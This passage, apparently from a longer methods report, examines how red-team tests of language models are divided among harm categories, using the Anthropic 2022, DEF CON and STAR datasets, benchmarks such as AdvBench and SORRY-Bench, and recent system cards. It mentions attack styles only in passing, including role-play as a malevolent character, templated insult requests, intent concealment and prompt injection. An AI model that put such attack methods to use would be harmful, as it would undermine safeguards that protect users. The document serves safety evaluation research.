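If the weapon's severity is 1,000 instead, the shares reverse. The break-even point is 10,000, and few organisers could say with confidence whether a given weapon falls above or below it. Averaging the estimates does not help much. An organiser who thinks 1,000 and 100,000 equally likely has an average severity of 50,500, which still gives the weapon 83% of the tests. When estimates differ this widely, the highest one largely determines the average, so the most alarmed person has the most influence on the mix.

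Expected harm is nevertheless the standard basis for setting priorities in risk management, and the ISO 31000 standard recommends making effort proportional to it. Benchmark designers rarely try to set priorities this way. Yu and colleagues found that only 36 of the 210 benchmarks they examined distinguished levels of severity, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for those levels.

One source of weights is a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their own. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study run between September and November 2025, with 272 experts from 37 countries and a list of 24 risks. The experts rated severity only for risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. For each risk, they divided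 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The table gives the top five risks if nobody takes further precautions specific to AI.

| Risk | Mean severity, out of 5 | Average probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 3.49 | 21.5% |
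| Competitive dynamics, such as a race between developers | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% |

These scores are hard to turn into a test plan. The means lie within 0.05 of each other, on a scale whose middle level covers 1 to 99 casualties and whose top level starts at a million deaths. Dividing tests by mean severity would give all five risks nearly the same number, while dividing them by the probability of catastrophe would give dangerous capabilities 1.7 times as many as false information. Competitive dynamics and power centralisation mostly concern what companies and states do, so a red-teamer could learn little about them by talking to a chatbot.

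The figures are also opinions, which Saeri and colleagues say summarise what the panel believed and are not calibrated frequencies. The panel consisted of AI risk specialists, 79% of them from Europe or North America, and people already worried about AI may have been more likely to take part. Earlier research suggests that specialists give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than people with a record of accurate forecasting do. Saeri and colleagues add that raters may have found the severity levels easier to picture for security harms than for gradual social change. That sounds very much like availability bias. The rankings also depended on how the question was asked. Overreliance on AI ranked twentieth by severity but eighth when all the experts picked their three greatest concerns from the full list.

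An organiser can still use such a study to check her own weights. If she has given false information no weight, the ratings of 272 experts are a good reason to reconsider. But she should not copy those ratings for a household assistant, because the experts were rating risks to the whole world from all kinds of AI.

### Equal shares and informative tests

Giving every category the same number of tests requires no logs, incident records or severity scores, and it ensures that every listed harm gets tested. One version of SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge, has 300 questions in each of seven categories, as Kaur (2026) notes in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. But whoever draws up the taxonomy also sets the weights, perhaps without noticing. If the household organiser split medicines into deliberate poisoning and honest mistakes, medicines' share of the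 tests would rise from one sixth to two sevenths, though the danger had not changed.

The last candidate depends on what the organiser still needs to find out. After 100 tests on medicines and 20 failures, she knows the failure rate for medicines to within about 8 percentage points. Another 100 tests would narrow that to between 5 and 6 points. If she ran those 100 tests on debts instead, she would go from knowing nothing about the failure rate for debts to knowing it within about 10 points. The debt results would also be more likely to change what she does, since she already knows that the medical answers need work.

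Automated red-teaming can adjust the mix of harms as results arrive. *RedTWIZ* (2025), an automated attack system, includes several methods of dividing attacks among harm categories. Dividing them evenly had the lowest attack success rate, and the highest came from mostly repeating whatever had worked so far and occasionally trying something else. However, the number of successful attacks is a poor measure of how much testers learn. They learn very little from the fortieth successful attack on one topic, and a program that favors whatever has succeeded may drop a category after a few attempts that failed by chance.

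Predicting where tests will be productive is also difficult. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), researchers tried to forecast which of two attack-writing models would find the more effective prompt on a fixed budget. Their forecasts were right 63% of the time, while always picking the model that won more often would have been right 54% of the time.

The mix of tests chosen for learning can differ from the mix used for reporting. If the organiser publishes the number of tests and failures in each category, readers can apply whatever weights they prefer, which they could not do with only a single overall rate. The household example used the pilot's shares as weights in this way.

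### The case for testing catastrophes heavily

A developer could have good reasons to devote a third of its tests to weapons. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) argues that missing a model that helps a malicious person cause a catastrophe is worse than raising a false alarm. A company can also learn about common harms after release. If its assistant gives out thousands of wrong appeal dates, people will eventually complain, and the company can correct the assistant and perhaps compensate them, but nobody could do the same after an engineered pandemic. The Delphi panel put the chance of catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks at 12% over five years, even with pragmatic precautions. A tenth of that risk would still justify a great deal of testing.

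This argument needs no help from dread or availability.

Critics can reply that many of these tests measure the wrong thing. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that red-teaming exercises usually stop once harmful text appears, and that the reports rarely compare this text with what a determined person could do using an ordinary web search. They propose dividing people's performance on a task when using the model by their performance without it. A ratio of 1 means the model added nothing. A chatbot that repeats bomb instructions from a library book would fail a typical red-team test but score close to 1 on this measure. Vaccaro and colleagues also cite substantial disagreement among biosecurity experts about how much risk AI adds. In the appeal-date example, that kind of disagreement was enough to reverse the shares.

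People may also apply the argument too broadly. It supports testing the few routes by which a model might help someone kill very large numbers of people. "Weapons and explosives" is a much wider category, and the risk of a pandemic does not justify 300 conversations about pipe bombs.

On balance, heavy testing for catastrophes is sound for developers of the most capable models, provided that they measure how much the model adds to the risk. The case is much weaker for a company whose household assistant runs on a model that the original developer has already tested for those dangers. Such a company would probably protect more people by testing how its assistant handles questions about medicines and debts. High stakes do not settle how many tests to run in either case, because even a large number may show almost nothing about very rare harms.

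### What a clean result shows

Suppose the household team holds ten conversations about debts and the assistant answers correctly every time. At 95% confidence, its true failure rate could still be as high as 26%, because an assistant with that failure rate would pass ten tests in a row about one time in twenty (0.74^10 ≈ 0.05). For n tests without a failure, the upper limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n when n is large. After a hundred such tests the limit is about 3%. After only the seven self-harm tests possible under the WildChat proportions, it would be 35%.

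Kaur worked out what this means for rare harms. The table's second column is based on 520 tests, the size of AdvBench, a well-known set of harmful requests. The last column compares a model with the stated harm rate to one with half that rate, and gives the number of clean tests needed to shift the odds tenfold toward the safer model.

| True harm rate | Chance that 520 tests find nothing | Tests needed to get that chance below 5% | Clean tests needed to shift the odds tenfold |
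|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 299 | 458 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 2,995 | 4,602 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 29,956 | 46,049 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 299,572 | 460,514 |

For a fairly common harm, with a rate of 1 in 100, 520 clean tests shift the odds almost 14 to 1 toward the safer model. Even with one failure, the result would favour the safer model by about 7 to 1, since the worse model should have failed about five times. At 1 in 10,000, a clean result barely shifts the odds. Kaur concludes that for the rarest harms developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks and look for other kinds of evidence.

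Skilled attackers can supply some of the evidence that a model is safe. If an expert campaign would draw harmful help from 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones, its failure against a new model multiplies the odds that the model is acceptable by 9. Testers would need about 4,400 ordinary prompts to get equally strong evidence about a harm with a rate of 1 in 1,000. But if the campaign also succeeded against 85% of acceptable models, its failure would multiply the odds by only 1.5. These percentages are illustrative, and real ones are hard to find. Testers can measure the success rate against dangerous models by running the campaign on a model known to have the dangerous ability. Laboratories often build such models, Kaur writes, but almost none report the result.

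All these calculations assume that the tests are independent, but a red-teamer's fifty conversations are often variations on a few ideas. The usual correction divides the number of tests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of tests in each group and ρ is the correlation within a group. With fifty conversations per person and a correlation of only 0.1, the household team's 1,000 tests would provide about as much information as 170 independent ones.

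A result with no failures also applies only to the kind of request the team tested. If the assistant never failed in a hundred conversations with imaginary poisoners, the team still could not use that result to set an upper limit on how often the assistant misleads worried daughters.

The organiser can set a minimum number of tests for each category, whichever reference distribution she prefers. Ruling out a failure rate above 5% at 95% confidence takes 59 independent tests with no failures. Six categories would need 354 tests, leaving 646 of her 1,000. She could divide these among the categories according to expected harm, or hold them back until the first results show which categories she knows least about.

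## Measuring skew in existing red-team data and benchmarks

An organiser who has chosen a reference distribution can compare it with tests that already exist, such as her own team's conversations or a public dataset she would like to reuse. The work is mostly sorting and counting:

1. Put every item into one taxonomy.
2. Group the near-duplicates and keep one item from each group.
3. Count the items in each category and convert the counts to shares.
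4. Compare the shares with the reference distribution.
5. Repeat with a different taxonomy and see whether the answer changes.

The sorting takes the most effort, because datasets rarely use the same categories. One may have a single category for illegal activities where another separates tax fraud from drug use. Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) faced this problem in *SORRY-Bench* when they combined ten safety datasets. They merged the existing taxonomies, split up the vague categories, and had GPT-4 assign each item to a category. Four of the researchers then read everything GPT-4 had filed under "Others" and revised the taxonomy to cover it. They repeated this until all four agreed that the taxonomy, which by then had 44 categories, needed no more changes.

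Classification errors distort the counts of small categories most. Suppose a classifier sorts 10,000 items into 44 categories and misplaces 5% of them, spread evenly across the categories. Each category then receives about 12 misplaced items. This hardly changes the count for a category with 1,000 genuine items, but it doubles the count for one with 12, and the organiser may not notice that the category is nearly empty. She should check the smallest categories by hand.

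Near-duplicates can make a dataset look more thorough than it is. AdvBench, a well-known set of harmful requests, has about 500 items. In *Exploring Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs through Intent Concealment and Diversion*, Cui, Mao and colleagues (2025) found that 24 of them ask how to make a bomb. A model that has learned to refuse bomb requests will probably pass all 24. If AdvBench had no other repeats, keeping only one bomb request would cut the subject's share from 4.8% to 0.2%. To remove such repeats from their own dataset, Cui and colleagues compressed texts in pairs. If adding the second text barely enlarges the compressed file, the two are probably similar.

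Whether to use the figure before or after this step depends on the question. For measuring coverage, the 24 requests count as little more than one. But someone studying what people think of when they write harmful requests should keep the repeats, because 24 bomb requests in 500 items are evidence of what came to mind. Reporting both counts is safest.

Total variation distance combines the differences for each category into a single number, half the sum of their absolute values: d = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|, where pᵢ is category i's share of the tests and qᵢ is its share of the reference distribution. It is 0 if the two mixes are identical and 1 if they have no category in common. It also equals the share of tests that would have to move to another category to make the mixes match. In the household exercise, weapons, hate speech and self-harm had 29, 21 and 5 percentage points too many tests, so the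 distance from the pilot was 0.55, and 550 of the 1,000 conversations would have to move. The distance gives every misplaced test equal weight, whether it concerned pipe bombs or insults, so it should always be reported alongside the differences for each category, not alone.

### The Anthropic attacks of 2022

The models that Ganguli and colleagues tested are long out of date, but their data are unusually well documented. The dataset has 38,961 attacks by 324 crowdworkers in the US. About 50 of these workers wrote roughly 80% of the attacks, averaging about 620 each, while the others averaged 28. One busy worker's favorite subject could therefore show up in the totals for the whole dataset. Some workers also saved time by reusing templates. For example, they could ask for an insulting term for some group, starting with a given letter, and then change the group or the letter.

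Reviewers read a sample of 1,000 attacks and gave each one up to two of 20 topic tags. The five most common tags were discrimination and injustice, hate speech and offensive language, violence and incitement, non-violent unethical behaviour such as lying or cheating, and bullying and harassment. Less common tags included child abuse, self-harm, sexual exploitation and human trafficking, terrorism and organised crime, and animal abuse. Terrorism and child abuse must be among the most dreaded subjects on the list, so a simple tendency to choose dreaded harms would not produce this order.

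These tag counts do not represent the whole dataset. The sample was split evenly between attacks on two versions of the model, but the dataset contains 17,739 attacks on the first version and 3,081 on the second. To estimate the mix even for those two versions together, an analyst would have to give the sampled attacks on the first version almost six times as much weight as those on the second.

The tag "Other" was also common, which Ganguli and colleagues took as a sign that no fixed set of tags is likely to be complete. They saw no attacks that asked for harmful code, such as a program to knock a website offline, even though the models' training data included Python code. Attacks that asked the model to play a malevolent character were also missing, though the company's own staff had got harmful answers that way.

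The researchers noticed the missing code because they knew what they had trained the models on, and the missing role-play because they had tried it themselves. Counting what was in the dataset could not have revealed either gap. A taxonomy drawn only from the attacks under study has no empty categories, so at least some categories must come from another source.

### Three exercises and a set of complaints

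The most useful public comparison comes from Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024), in *STAR*, who set three red-team datasets beside real conversations that had gone wrong. They drew random samples of up to 4,000 conversations from each of these sources:

- the Anthropic attacks of 2022
- a three-day public contest at DEF CON, a hacker conference, where visitors attacked eight companies' models in August 2023
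- STAR, Google DeepMind's own exercise of January 2024, which gave each red-teamer a particular rule to make the model break
- conversations from 2023 that users of a proprietary model had flagged because it did something they did not want

A language model converted each conversation into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. Software then reduced each embedding to a point on a two-dimensional map and grouped nearby points into 20 clusters. Reviewers read the conversations and named the clusters. The table gives each cluster's share of each sample, calculated from the published counts and listed from most to least common among the flagged conversations.

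| Cluster | Flagged by users | Anthropic | DEF CON | STAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice, recommendations | 30.1% | 0.5% | 0.4% | 1.3% |
| Image analysis, software | 13.5% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Refusals, questions about AI training | 11.0% | 3.4% | 17.6% | 0.9% |
| Politically sensitive subjects | 5.7% | 3.4% | 3.1% | 6.6% |
| Model unable to respond | 5.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Facts on topics of public interest | 5.0% | 1.3% | 9.9% | 3.9% |
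| Creative writing, sexually explicit | 4.8% | 16.3% | 1.9% | 1.6% |
| Medical, wellness | 3.9% | 3.7% | 3.8% | 14.2% |
| Recommendations, other facts | 3.4% | 0.3% | 6.0% | 1.3% |
| Passwords and account security | 2.6% | 0.2% | 12.3% | 0.3% |
| Maths | 2.2% | 0.2% | 9.2% | 0.0% |
| Hatred of demographic groups | 2.2% | 9.2% | 3.9% | 9.7% |
| Gender and race bias, women | 2.1% | 3.7% | 1.2% | 25.5% |
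| Crime, malicious use | 1.7% | 15.0% | 7.1% | 3.2% |
| Racism | 1.7% | 2.0% | 2.1% | 16.2% |
| Drugs, explosives | 1.5% | 9.2% | 1.2% | 3.2% |
| US politics | 1.5% | 1.8% | 5.0% | 6.3% |
| Personal and financial data | 0.8% | 3.2% | 12.7% | 0.2% |
| Script and text editing, sexual content | 0.6% | 5.3% | 1.5% | 4.8% |
| Requests for help with malicious acts | 0.4% | 21.2% | 0.9% | 1.0% |

Requests for help with malicious acts were the largest cluster in the Anthropic sample, at 21%, and the smallest among the flagged conversations, at 0.4%. Advice made up 0.5% of the Anthropic sample but 30% of the flagged conversations. The total variation distance from the flagged conversations, which summarizes the differences across all clusters, was about 0.70 for Anthropic, 0.55 for DEF CON and 0.69 for STAR. Chance explains very little of this, since two random samples of this size from the same source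 would typically be about 0.04 apart.

The three exercises concentrated on different harms. Anthropic's crowdworkers favoured crime and explicit stories, the DEF CON visitors tried to extract passwords and personal data, and STAR's red-teamers mostly tried to get biased remarks about race and gender, as their instructions asked. The distances between the red-team samples are 0.59 for Anthropic and STAR, 0.63 for Anthropic and DEF CON, and 0.66 for DEF CON and STAR. The samples differ from one another about as much as they differ from the flagged conversations.

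All three exercises under-represent advice and software, which together make up 44% of the flagged conversations but only 0.6% of the Anthropic sample, 0.7% of DEF CON and 1.3% of STAR. That shortfall accounts for more than 60% of the distance for both Anthropic and STAR, and nearly 80% for DEF CON. Pooling all 11,626 red-team conversations still leaves a distance of 0.54, barely better than DEF CON alone.

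This is a reason to doubt that a larger or more varied team would fix a skew. The excesses differed and partly cancelled out when pooled, but the omissions were shared, so pooling did not remove them. Availability could produce a shared omission like this, but so could any instruction to attack a model, since few people would think of asking for a recommendation as an attack.

### How much the distances depend on the method

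Many of the complaints in flagged conversations are not about harm. Two clusters, which together make up 16% of the flagged sample, consist largely of cases where the model refused or could not respond. The advice cluster presumably groups dangerous medical or financial advice with dull recipes under one label. Weighting the flagged conversations by severity might produce a mix quite different from the one in the table.

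Users flag only the mistakes they notice, so even a cluster that makes up 30% of complaints could be missing some of the worst advice.

The clusters group conversations by subject, but two conversations on the same subject can test very different things. For example, medical subjects make up between 3.7% and 3.9% of the flagged, Anthropic and DEF CON samples, so the two red-teaming exercises gave medicine almost the same share as the flagged sample did. If the red-teamers posed as poisoners while the users were worried about a sick parent, the similar shares are little evidence that the exercises tested the right medical risks.

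Some of the differences between the samples reflect differences between the tasks. Users of the proprietary model could upload pictures and documents, but the red-teamers in STAR could not, so they could not produce an image-analysis failure. Weidinger and colleagues add that the embeddings may respond to the style of a model's replies as well as to the subject. Each source involved different models, so the embeddings could differ even where people had asked about the same things.

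Because the researchers cut every sample to a similar size, the shares do not show how many tests of each kind the full datasets contained. The Anthropic sample had 20 conversations in the advice cluster, which suggests about 200 in the full dataset, or about 0.5% of its 38,961 conversations. That would be enough for a rough estimate of failure rates if the conversations were independent and well labelled. The single conversation about images or software suggests about ten in the full dataset, which would be too few.

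Merging clusters is an easy way to test how much the taxonomy matters. The third row of the next table merges the 20 clusters into eight groups, for example by joining crime with malicious acts and explosives, advice with medicine, and maths with software. The last row keeps all 20 clusters but gives each an equal share in the reference distribution.

| Comparison | Anthropic | DEF CON | STAR |
|---|---|---|---|
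| 20 clusters, compared with flagged conversations | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| The same, without the two refusal clusters | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Eight merged groups | 0.67 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| 20 clusters, compared with equal shares | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.48 |

Leaving out the refusals changes little. Merging clusters has a larger effect, and it can never raise a distance, because a surplus in one cluster can offset a shortage in another cluster merged with it. STAR's many medical conversations offset some of its shortage of advice, and DEF CON's maths problems offset some of its shortage of software. The Anthropic figure hardly changes because its largest surpluses are mostly in one merged group, which had no shortages to offset.

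DEF CON is closest in every row, so that finding is fairly robust. Whether Anthropic or STAR is further away depends on the method, and the difference between 0.70 and 0.69 is too small to mean much. The flagged conversations are themselves 0.41 away from equal shares, so real complaints are unevenly distributed too.

Whether the Anthropic data look heavy on hate speech or on crime also depends on whether one uses the tags or the clusters. The two most common tags in Ganguli and colleagues' data were discrimination and hate speech. In the eight merged clusters, hate and bias make up 15% of the Anthropic sample, while crime, malicious acts, drugs and explosives make up 45%. Part of the difference comes from how the two teams drew their samples, but a racist insult can easily get both of the top two tags, while requests for help with crimes may be spread over several of the others.

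### Imbalance in benchmarks

Benchmarks are also skewed, even though their designers can choose every item. Xie and colleagues sorted ten datasets into their 44 categories. The categories with the most items included system intrusion, fraud, sexual content and social stereotypes. Self-harm had roughly a third as many items as fraud, and crimes against animals and violations of personal privacy also had few items. Some of the datasets had no category for legal advice or political campaigning.

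Xie and colleagues describe these datasets as imbalanced, which implies that the reference distribution is an equal split across categories. The ten datasets had about three items on sexual content for each one on self-harm, so by that standard they had too little on self-harm relative to sexual content. Compared with the WildChat figures, they had far too much, because requests for sexual content there outnumbered requests about self-harm by more than 100 to 1. An equal split is easier to defend here than a copy of WildChat, but it is still a choice, which is hard to see when the datasets are simply called "imbalanced".

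The researchers' own benchmark has 440 requests, ten in each of the 44 categories. After they removed duplicates and poor items from the older datasets, many categories had fewer than ten requests left, so they had to write more. Only 26 of the 440 requests were identical to older items. Giving each category the same number of requests corrected the imbalance, but ten requests are too few to rule out even a fairly high failure rate in a category.

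A dataset's wording can be skewed as well as its subjects. Every AdvBench item is a command, such as one to write a tutorial, and models sometimes respond differently when the same request is phrased as a question. Xie and colleagues therefore produced 20 variants of each request, including questions, slang, misspellings and other languages, for 8,800 additional prompts.

A benchmark category can also cover a topic without testing for the relevant harm. SORRY-Bench includes legal advice, but it scores only whether a model fulfils the request or refuses. A model that gives the correct appeal deadline gets the same score as one that gives a false deadline, and a model that refuses to answer does better than both. The organiser of the household exercise could run this benchmark and mark legal advice as covered without learning anything about the harm that worries her.

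### Newer datasets and system cards

Datasets from the past two years are often more even or much larger, though not always broader. For their own dataset, Cui and colleagues collected 319 harmful requests in six categories:

| Category | Requests |
|---|---|
| Evading the law | 65 |
| Sexual content | 57 |
| Self-harm | 52 |
| Violence | 51 |
| Contraband | 49 |
| Malware | 45 |

The distance from an equal split is only 0.05, but all six categories describe requests for something the model shouldn't provide, so none of them covers wrong answers to reasonable questions. The researchers could have included such questions, since one of their sources was a Reddit legal advice forum where many people ask about ordinary problems, but they wanted crime-related discussions.

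*SafeAtlas-VL* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset of 1.5 million items for training software that judges whether images and conversations about them are safe. It is about 15 times as large as an earlier dataset, SPA-VL, which had about 100,000 items. Wang and colleagues built their taxonomy on SPA-VL's, increasing the number of categories from 13 to 15 and subcategories from 53 to 55.

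Their method also shows how a taxonomy can determine what gets into a dataset. They began with more than 200 million photographs from the internet, plus AI-generated images. Language models wrote over 8,480 short descriptions of scenes that would illustrate the 55 subcategories, and a program kept an image only if it was similar enough to one of these descriptions. A picture of a harm that nobody had listed would probably have been excluded. Someone would have to look through a sample of the rejected images to estimate how many such pictures there were, because the finished dataset doesn't include them.

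Most public evidence on the newest models comes from system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with a release. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) assesses dangerous capabilities under three headings: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) quotes OpenAI's conclusion that both models reached its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity and its lower "High" threshold for biology and chemistry.

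Anthropic's priorities that month looked similar. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026), the two names refer to the same underlying model, and the version open to everyone has extra safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. The system card covers more than those two subjects. The contents list in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes harmlessness, covert influence campaigns and prompt injection (hiding instructions in material that the model will read).

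Outside testers also give catastrophic misuse a prominent place. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, run by the AI testing company Gray Swan, covers nine risk areas with 17 benchmarks and counts 8.5 million red-teaming conversations. Its benchmarks for chemical and biological misuse each cover 54 models and measure the chance that a single attack gets past a model's safeguards. For chemical weapons, that chance was 1.4% with GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% with Google's Gemini 4 Neon, another November release.

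Such headings are not a reliable measure of how testing effort was divided. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) notes that biological capabilities take up pages 7 to 22 of OpenAI's document, but one of the evaluations described there uses only 21 unpublished experimental results. Many of these evaluations also measure what a model can do, such as predict how an experiment will turn out. They were not designed to sample the harms that users encounter, so a mismatch with user complaints would be weak evidence about their quality.

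Other recent cards do cover more ordinary harms. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results on illegal substances, surveillance, child safety, mental health and elections. OpenAI's October *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on health, mental health, users under 18 and hallucinations, and another on the model's performance in cases that users had flagged. A wrong appeal date might belong under hallucinations.

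That last kind of test targets the gap in the STAR table because it starts from what went wrong for users, not from what a red-teamer thought to try. OpenAI had already tested GPT-6 Astra on difficult requests from both real use and human red-teaming, according to the model's safety overview. The two sources should miss different harms, since red-teamers can test for rare catastrophes that no user has yet caused, while users run into everyday failures that red-teamers wouldn't bother to imagine.

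## Separating psychological bias from instructions, pay and policy

A red-teamer may leave everyday failures untested because they never occur to her, because she is following instructions, because she is paid per conversation, or because she avoids subjects that upset her. Any of these can leave the same gap in the data, but they call for different remedies. A checklist would help a team that hadn't thought to test for failures involving debt, but it would do little for a team that tested insults because it was paid per conversation and they were quickest to test.

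Anthropic's 2022 exercise is a good case for comparing these explanations, because Ganguli and colleagues described in detail how they instructed, paid and protected their workers.

### Instructions and examples

The instructions asked workers to get the assistant to say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things". An insult fits all three adjectives, while a wrong answer about ibuprofen fits only the last. A worker with no psychological bias could therefore have written mostly insults by following the instructions. Discrimination and hate speech were the two most common tags in the sample that reviewers read.

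The wording may also explain why nobody asked for harmful code, since "say" suggests talk. Ganguli and colleagues acknowledge that they could have told workers such attacks were welcome. They kept the instructions more open to encourage creativity, and they write that the right balance is unclear.

Workers also saw a short list of example topics. A subject on that list may be common because workers copied it, rather than because it came easily to mind. Other parts of the task encouraged variety. Workers had to avoid obvious profanity and describe each attack before starting it, and the five conversations in a set were typically on five different topics.

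Google DeepMind's STAR exercise is a clearer case of instructions causing skew. It asked for biased remarks about race and gender, and two clusters on those subjects made up 42% of its sample. An organiser who suspects her wording is causing skew can split the team at random and give each half different instructions. If the share of insults is much smaller in the half whose instructions say only "harmful" instead of the three adjectives, the original wording caused many of the insults.

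### Payment by the set

Of the 324 workers, 307 came through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. They earned $7.50 to $9.50 for each set of five conversations, whether or not their attacks worked. They could finish at least two sets an hour, earning $15 to $19, and a worker who finished four would have earned $30 to $38.

Ganguli and colleagues blame this incentive for the insult templates that some workers reused. Combining 20 target groups with 26 first letters would yield 520 attacks, close to the average of about 620 for the busiest workers.

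Pay explains the repetition in the tests better than it explains the choice of insults as their subject. A worker could just as easily have built a template around appeal deadlines, changing the benefit and the state each time. Payment by the set probably encourages workers to repeat their first idea, so a small initial preference for insults, whatever its source, could lead to hundreds of tests.

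The pay scheme also gave workers no reason to move to subjects where the model was weaker. Requests for advice on committing violence seemed to succeed more often than attempts to draw out offensive language, yet hate speech stayed near the top of the list.

The other 17 workers came through Upwork, a site for hiring freelancers, and earned $20 an hour. If they rarely used templates, that would support the pay explanation, but only weakly, because the group is small and may have differed from the others in more than pay. Ganguli and colleagues adjusted for the platform when they analysed how well attacks worked, but an analyst would have to do the same for topics. In a new exercise, the organiser could assign the two pay schemes at random.

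### Permission to avoid upsetting subjects

Child abuse, self-harm and terrorism were among the less common tags, although people dread them. The instructions may explain this. They encouraged workers to stay within their own risk tolerance, and no topic was compulsory. A worker could believe that child abuse was the most important thing to test and still avoid it.

The ranking therefore fits avoidance at least as well as over-weighting. It doesn't rule out dread, because the same feeling could draw some workers toward a subject and drive others away. It also fits the explanation that workers had been asked for offensive remarks. Tag counts can't distinguish these explanations because they don't measure how severe each harm is or how easily it comes to mind.

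Avoidance could also have affected the tagging. Reviewers saw a preview of each disturbing conversation and could skip it. If they skipped conversations about child abuse more often than those about lying, the tag counts would understate how often workers had chosen child abuse as a subject. A record of skips by topic would show whether this happened.

Reviewers reported little distress, but one would also expect this if they were avoiding material that upset them. In 49 survey responses from 15 people, the average rating for feeling upset was 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 4. The survey initially went out after every ten tasks, or 100 conversations, so it would have missed anyone who disliked the work and left early, and reviewers who stayed could skip whatever bothered them.

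In the household exercise, the organiser could ask each red-teamer privately, before testing starts, which subjects she would rather avoid. If half the team opted out of self-harm, its share of the tests could fall by half even though nobody thought it unimportant.

Forbidding opt-outs would make the data easier to interpret, but it could seriously harm red-teamers. Gillespie and colleagues describe people who have to think like a harasser or a sex trafficker, and warn of "moral injury", the distress that comes from acting against one's own moral code. They add that employees may not be able to refuse a red-teaming request. A company's staff could therefore run many tests on a subject that freelancers avoid, even if both groups feel the same way about it.

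### Policy, law and reputation

Companies also have commercial reasons to test for some harms more than others. Gillespie and colleagues mention business customers who want chatbots that don't invent facts. They also cite Air Canada, which was held liable in 2024 for a false claim by its customer-service chatbot. If another airline spent half its tests on refund rules, an outsider might suspect that one memorable story had distorted its judgement, but the airline could reply that the ruling had changed its legal risk.

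Policy and psychological bias could both influence the choice, since a scandal can raise the real cost of a failure and also make that failure easier to think of. Documents written before the tests can help separate the two. A policy reason should appear in them, with some estimate of the fines or contracts at stake. The reason is less convincing if staff first give it when somebody questions the results.

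Reputation also affects which tests outsiders get to see. Ganguli and colleagues listed bad publicity from cherry-picked examples among the drawbacks of releasing their data, and said most organisations that red-team have strong incentives not to share what they find. They also filtered the data for personal information before publishing it. The full data included a cluster of 916 attacks that sought such information, so anyone counting privacy attacks in the public version should check what the filter removed.

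Terms of service can discourage outside researchers from testing the most dangerous subjects. One researcher told Alvarado Garcia and colleagues that OpenAI had cut off his lab's access after flagging its red-teaming as a violation. A lab that depends on such access might reasonably choose milder requests, even if its members are very worried about the severe ones.

### How practitioners explain their choices

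Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed 22 people who had built or reused red-teaming datasets. Fifteen were PhD students and only three worked in industry, so the interviews are better evidence about academic research than about company practice. All 22 had computer science backgrounds, and none reported working with experts from other fields on red-teaming.

Their training affected what they thought the job was. Twenty of them treated red-teaming as a search through an enormous space of possible prompts and cared about success rates, diversity and efficiency. The other two, who came from language processing, treated it as detecting bad content, such as hate speech or self-contradiction. Someone who sees the task as a search may have little reason to care which harm a successful prompt involves.

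Ten participants reused existing datasets and usually kept the harm categories along with the prompts. Two took harmful instructions from AdvBench, the dataset with 24 bomb requests. Another used the 14 categories of BeaverTails, a collection of harmful questions, and complained that most of its items reworded the same few actions. Some picked a dataset because earlier papers had used it, which makes results comparable. Testing these researchers for bias could miss the cause, because somebody else chose the harms years earlier.

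Participants also made their own judgements. One mostly used requests for illegal advice because he considered them "most important and most straightforward", and used fewer about fake celebrity news. Importance concerns severity, but straightforwardness may only mean that such requests are easy to write or label. Another participant's team collected social stigmas from papers and conversations, then kept those that looked reasonable to the team and to people living in the US. A third wanted to check models against the EU's AI Act, a regulatory motive that needs no psychological explanation.

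One participant's account resembles availability bias. He became interested in red-teaming after seeing Reddit users share ChatGPT's detailed answers about robbery. But interviews can only collect the reasons people are aware of, and few people would say they tested a harm because it was the first to come to mind. The interviews show that background, convenience, regulation and inherited categories all influence the choice of harms, but not how large each influence is or how much of the choice is due to bias.

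### Experiments on people who attack networks

Researchers have looked for bias more directly in another kind of red-teamer, security professionals who break into computer networks. In *Exploratory Analysis of Decision-Making Biases of Professional Red Teamers*, Gutzwiller, Rheem and colleagues (2024) reanalysed a two-day exercise with 139 professionals. They found signs of confirmation bias (favouring evidence for what one already believes) and of framing effects (responding differently when the same facts are worded differently). Framing seems to have reduced how often the attackers interacted with systems on the network, though the analysis was exploratory.

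GAMBiT, a project funded by the US intelligence research agency IARPA, tried to trigger biases in attackers that defenders could exploit. In *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT)* (Beltz, Chen and colleagues, 2025), 61 skilled attackers each spent two eight-hour days trying to steal data from a simulated business. For 41 of them, the network contained bait designed to trigger five biases. Separately, software estimated each bias from the attackers' behaviour.

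| Bias | Example of bait | What the software counted as a sign |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Files with eye-catching names | Targeting accounts or machines with names like "admin" |
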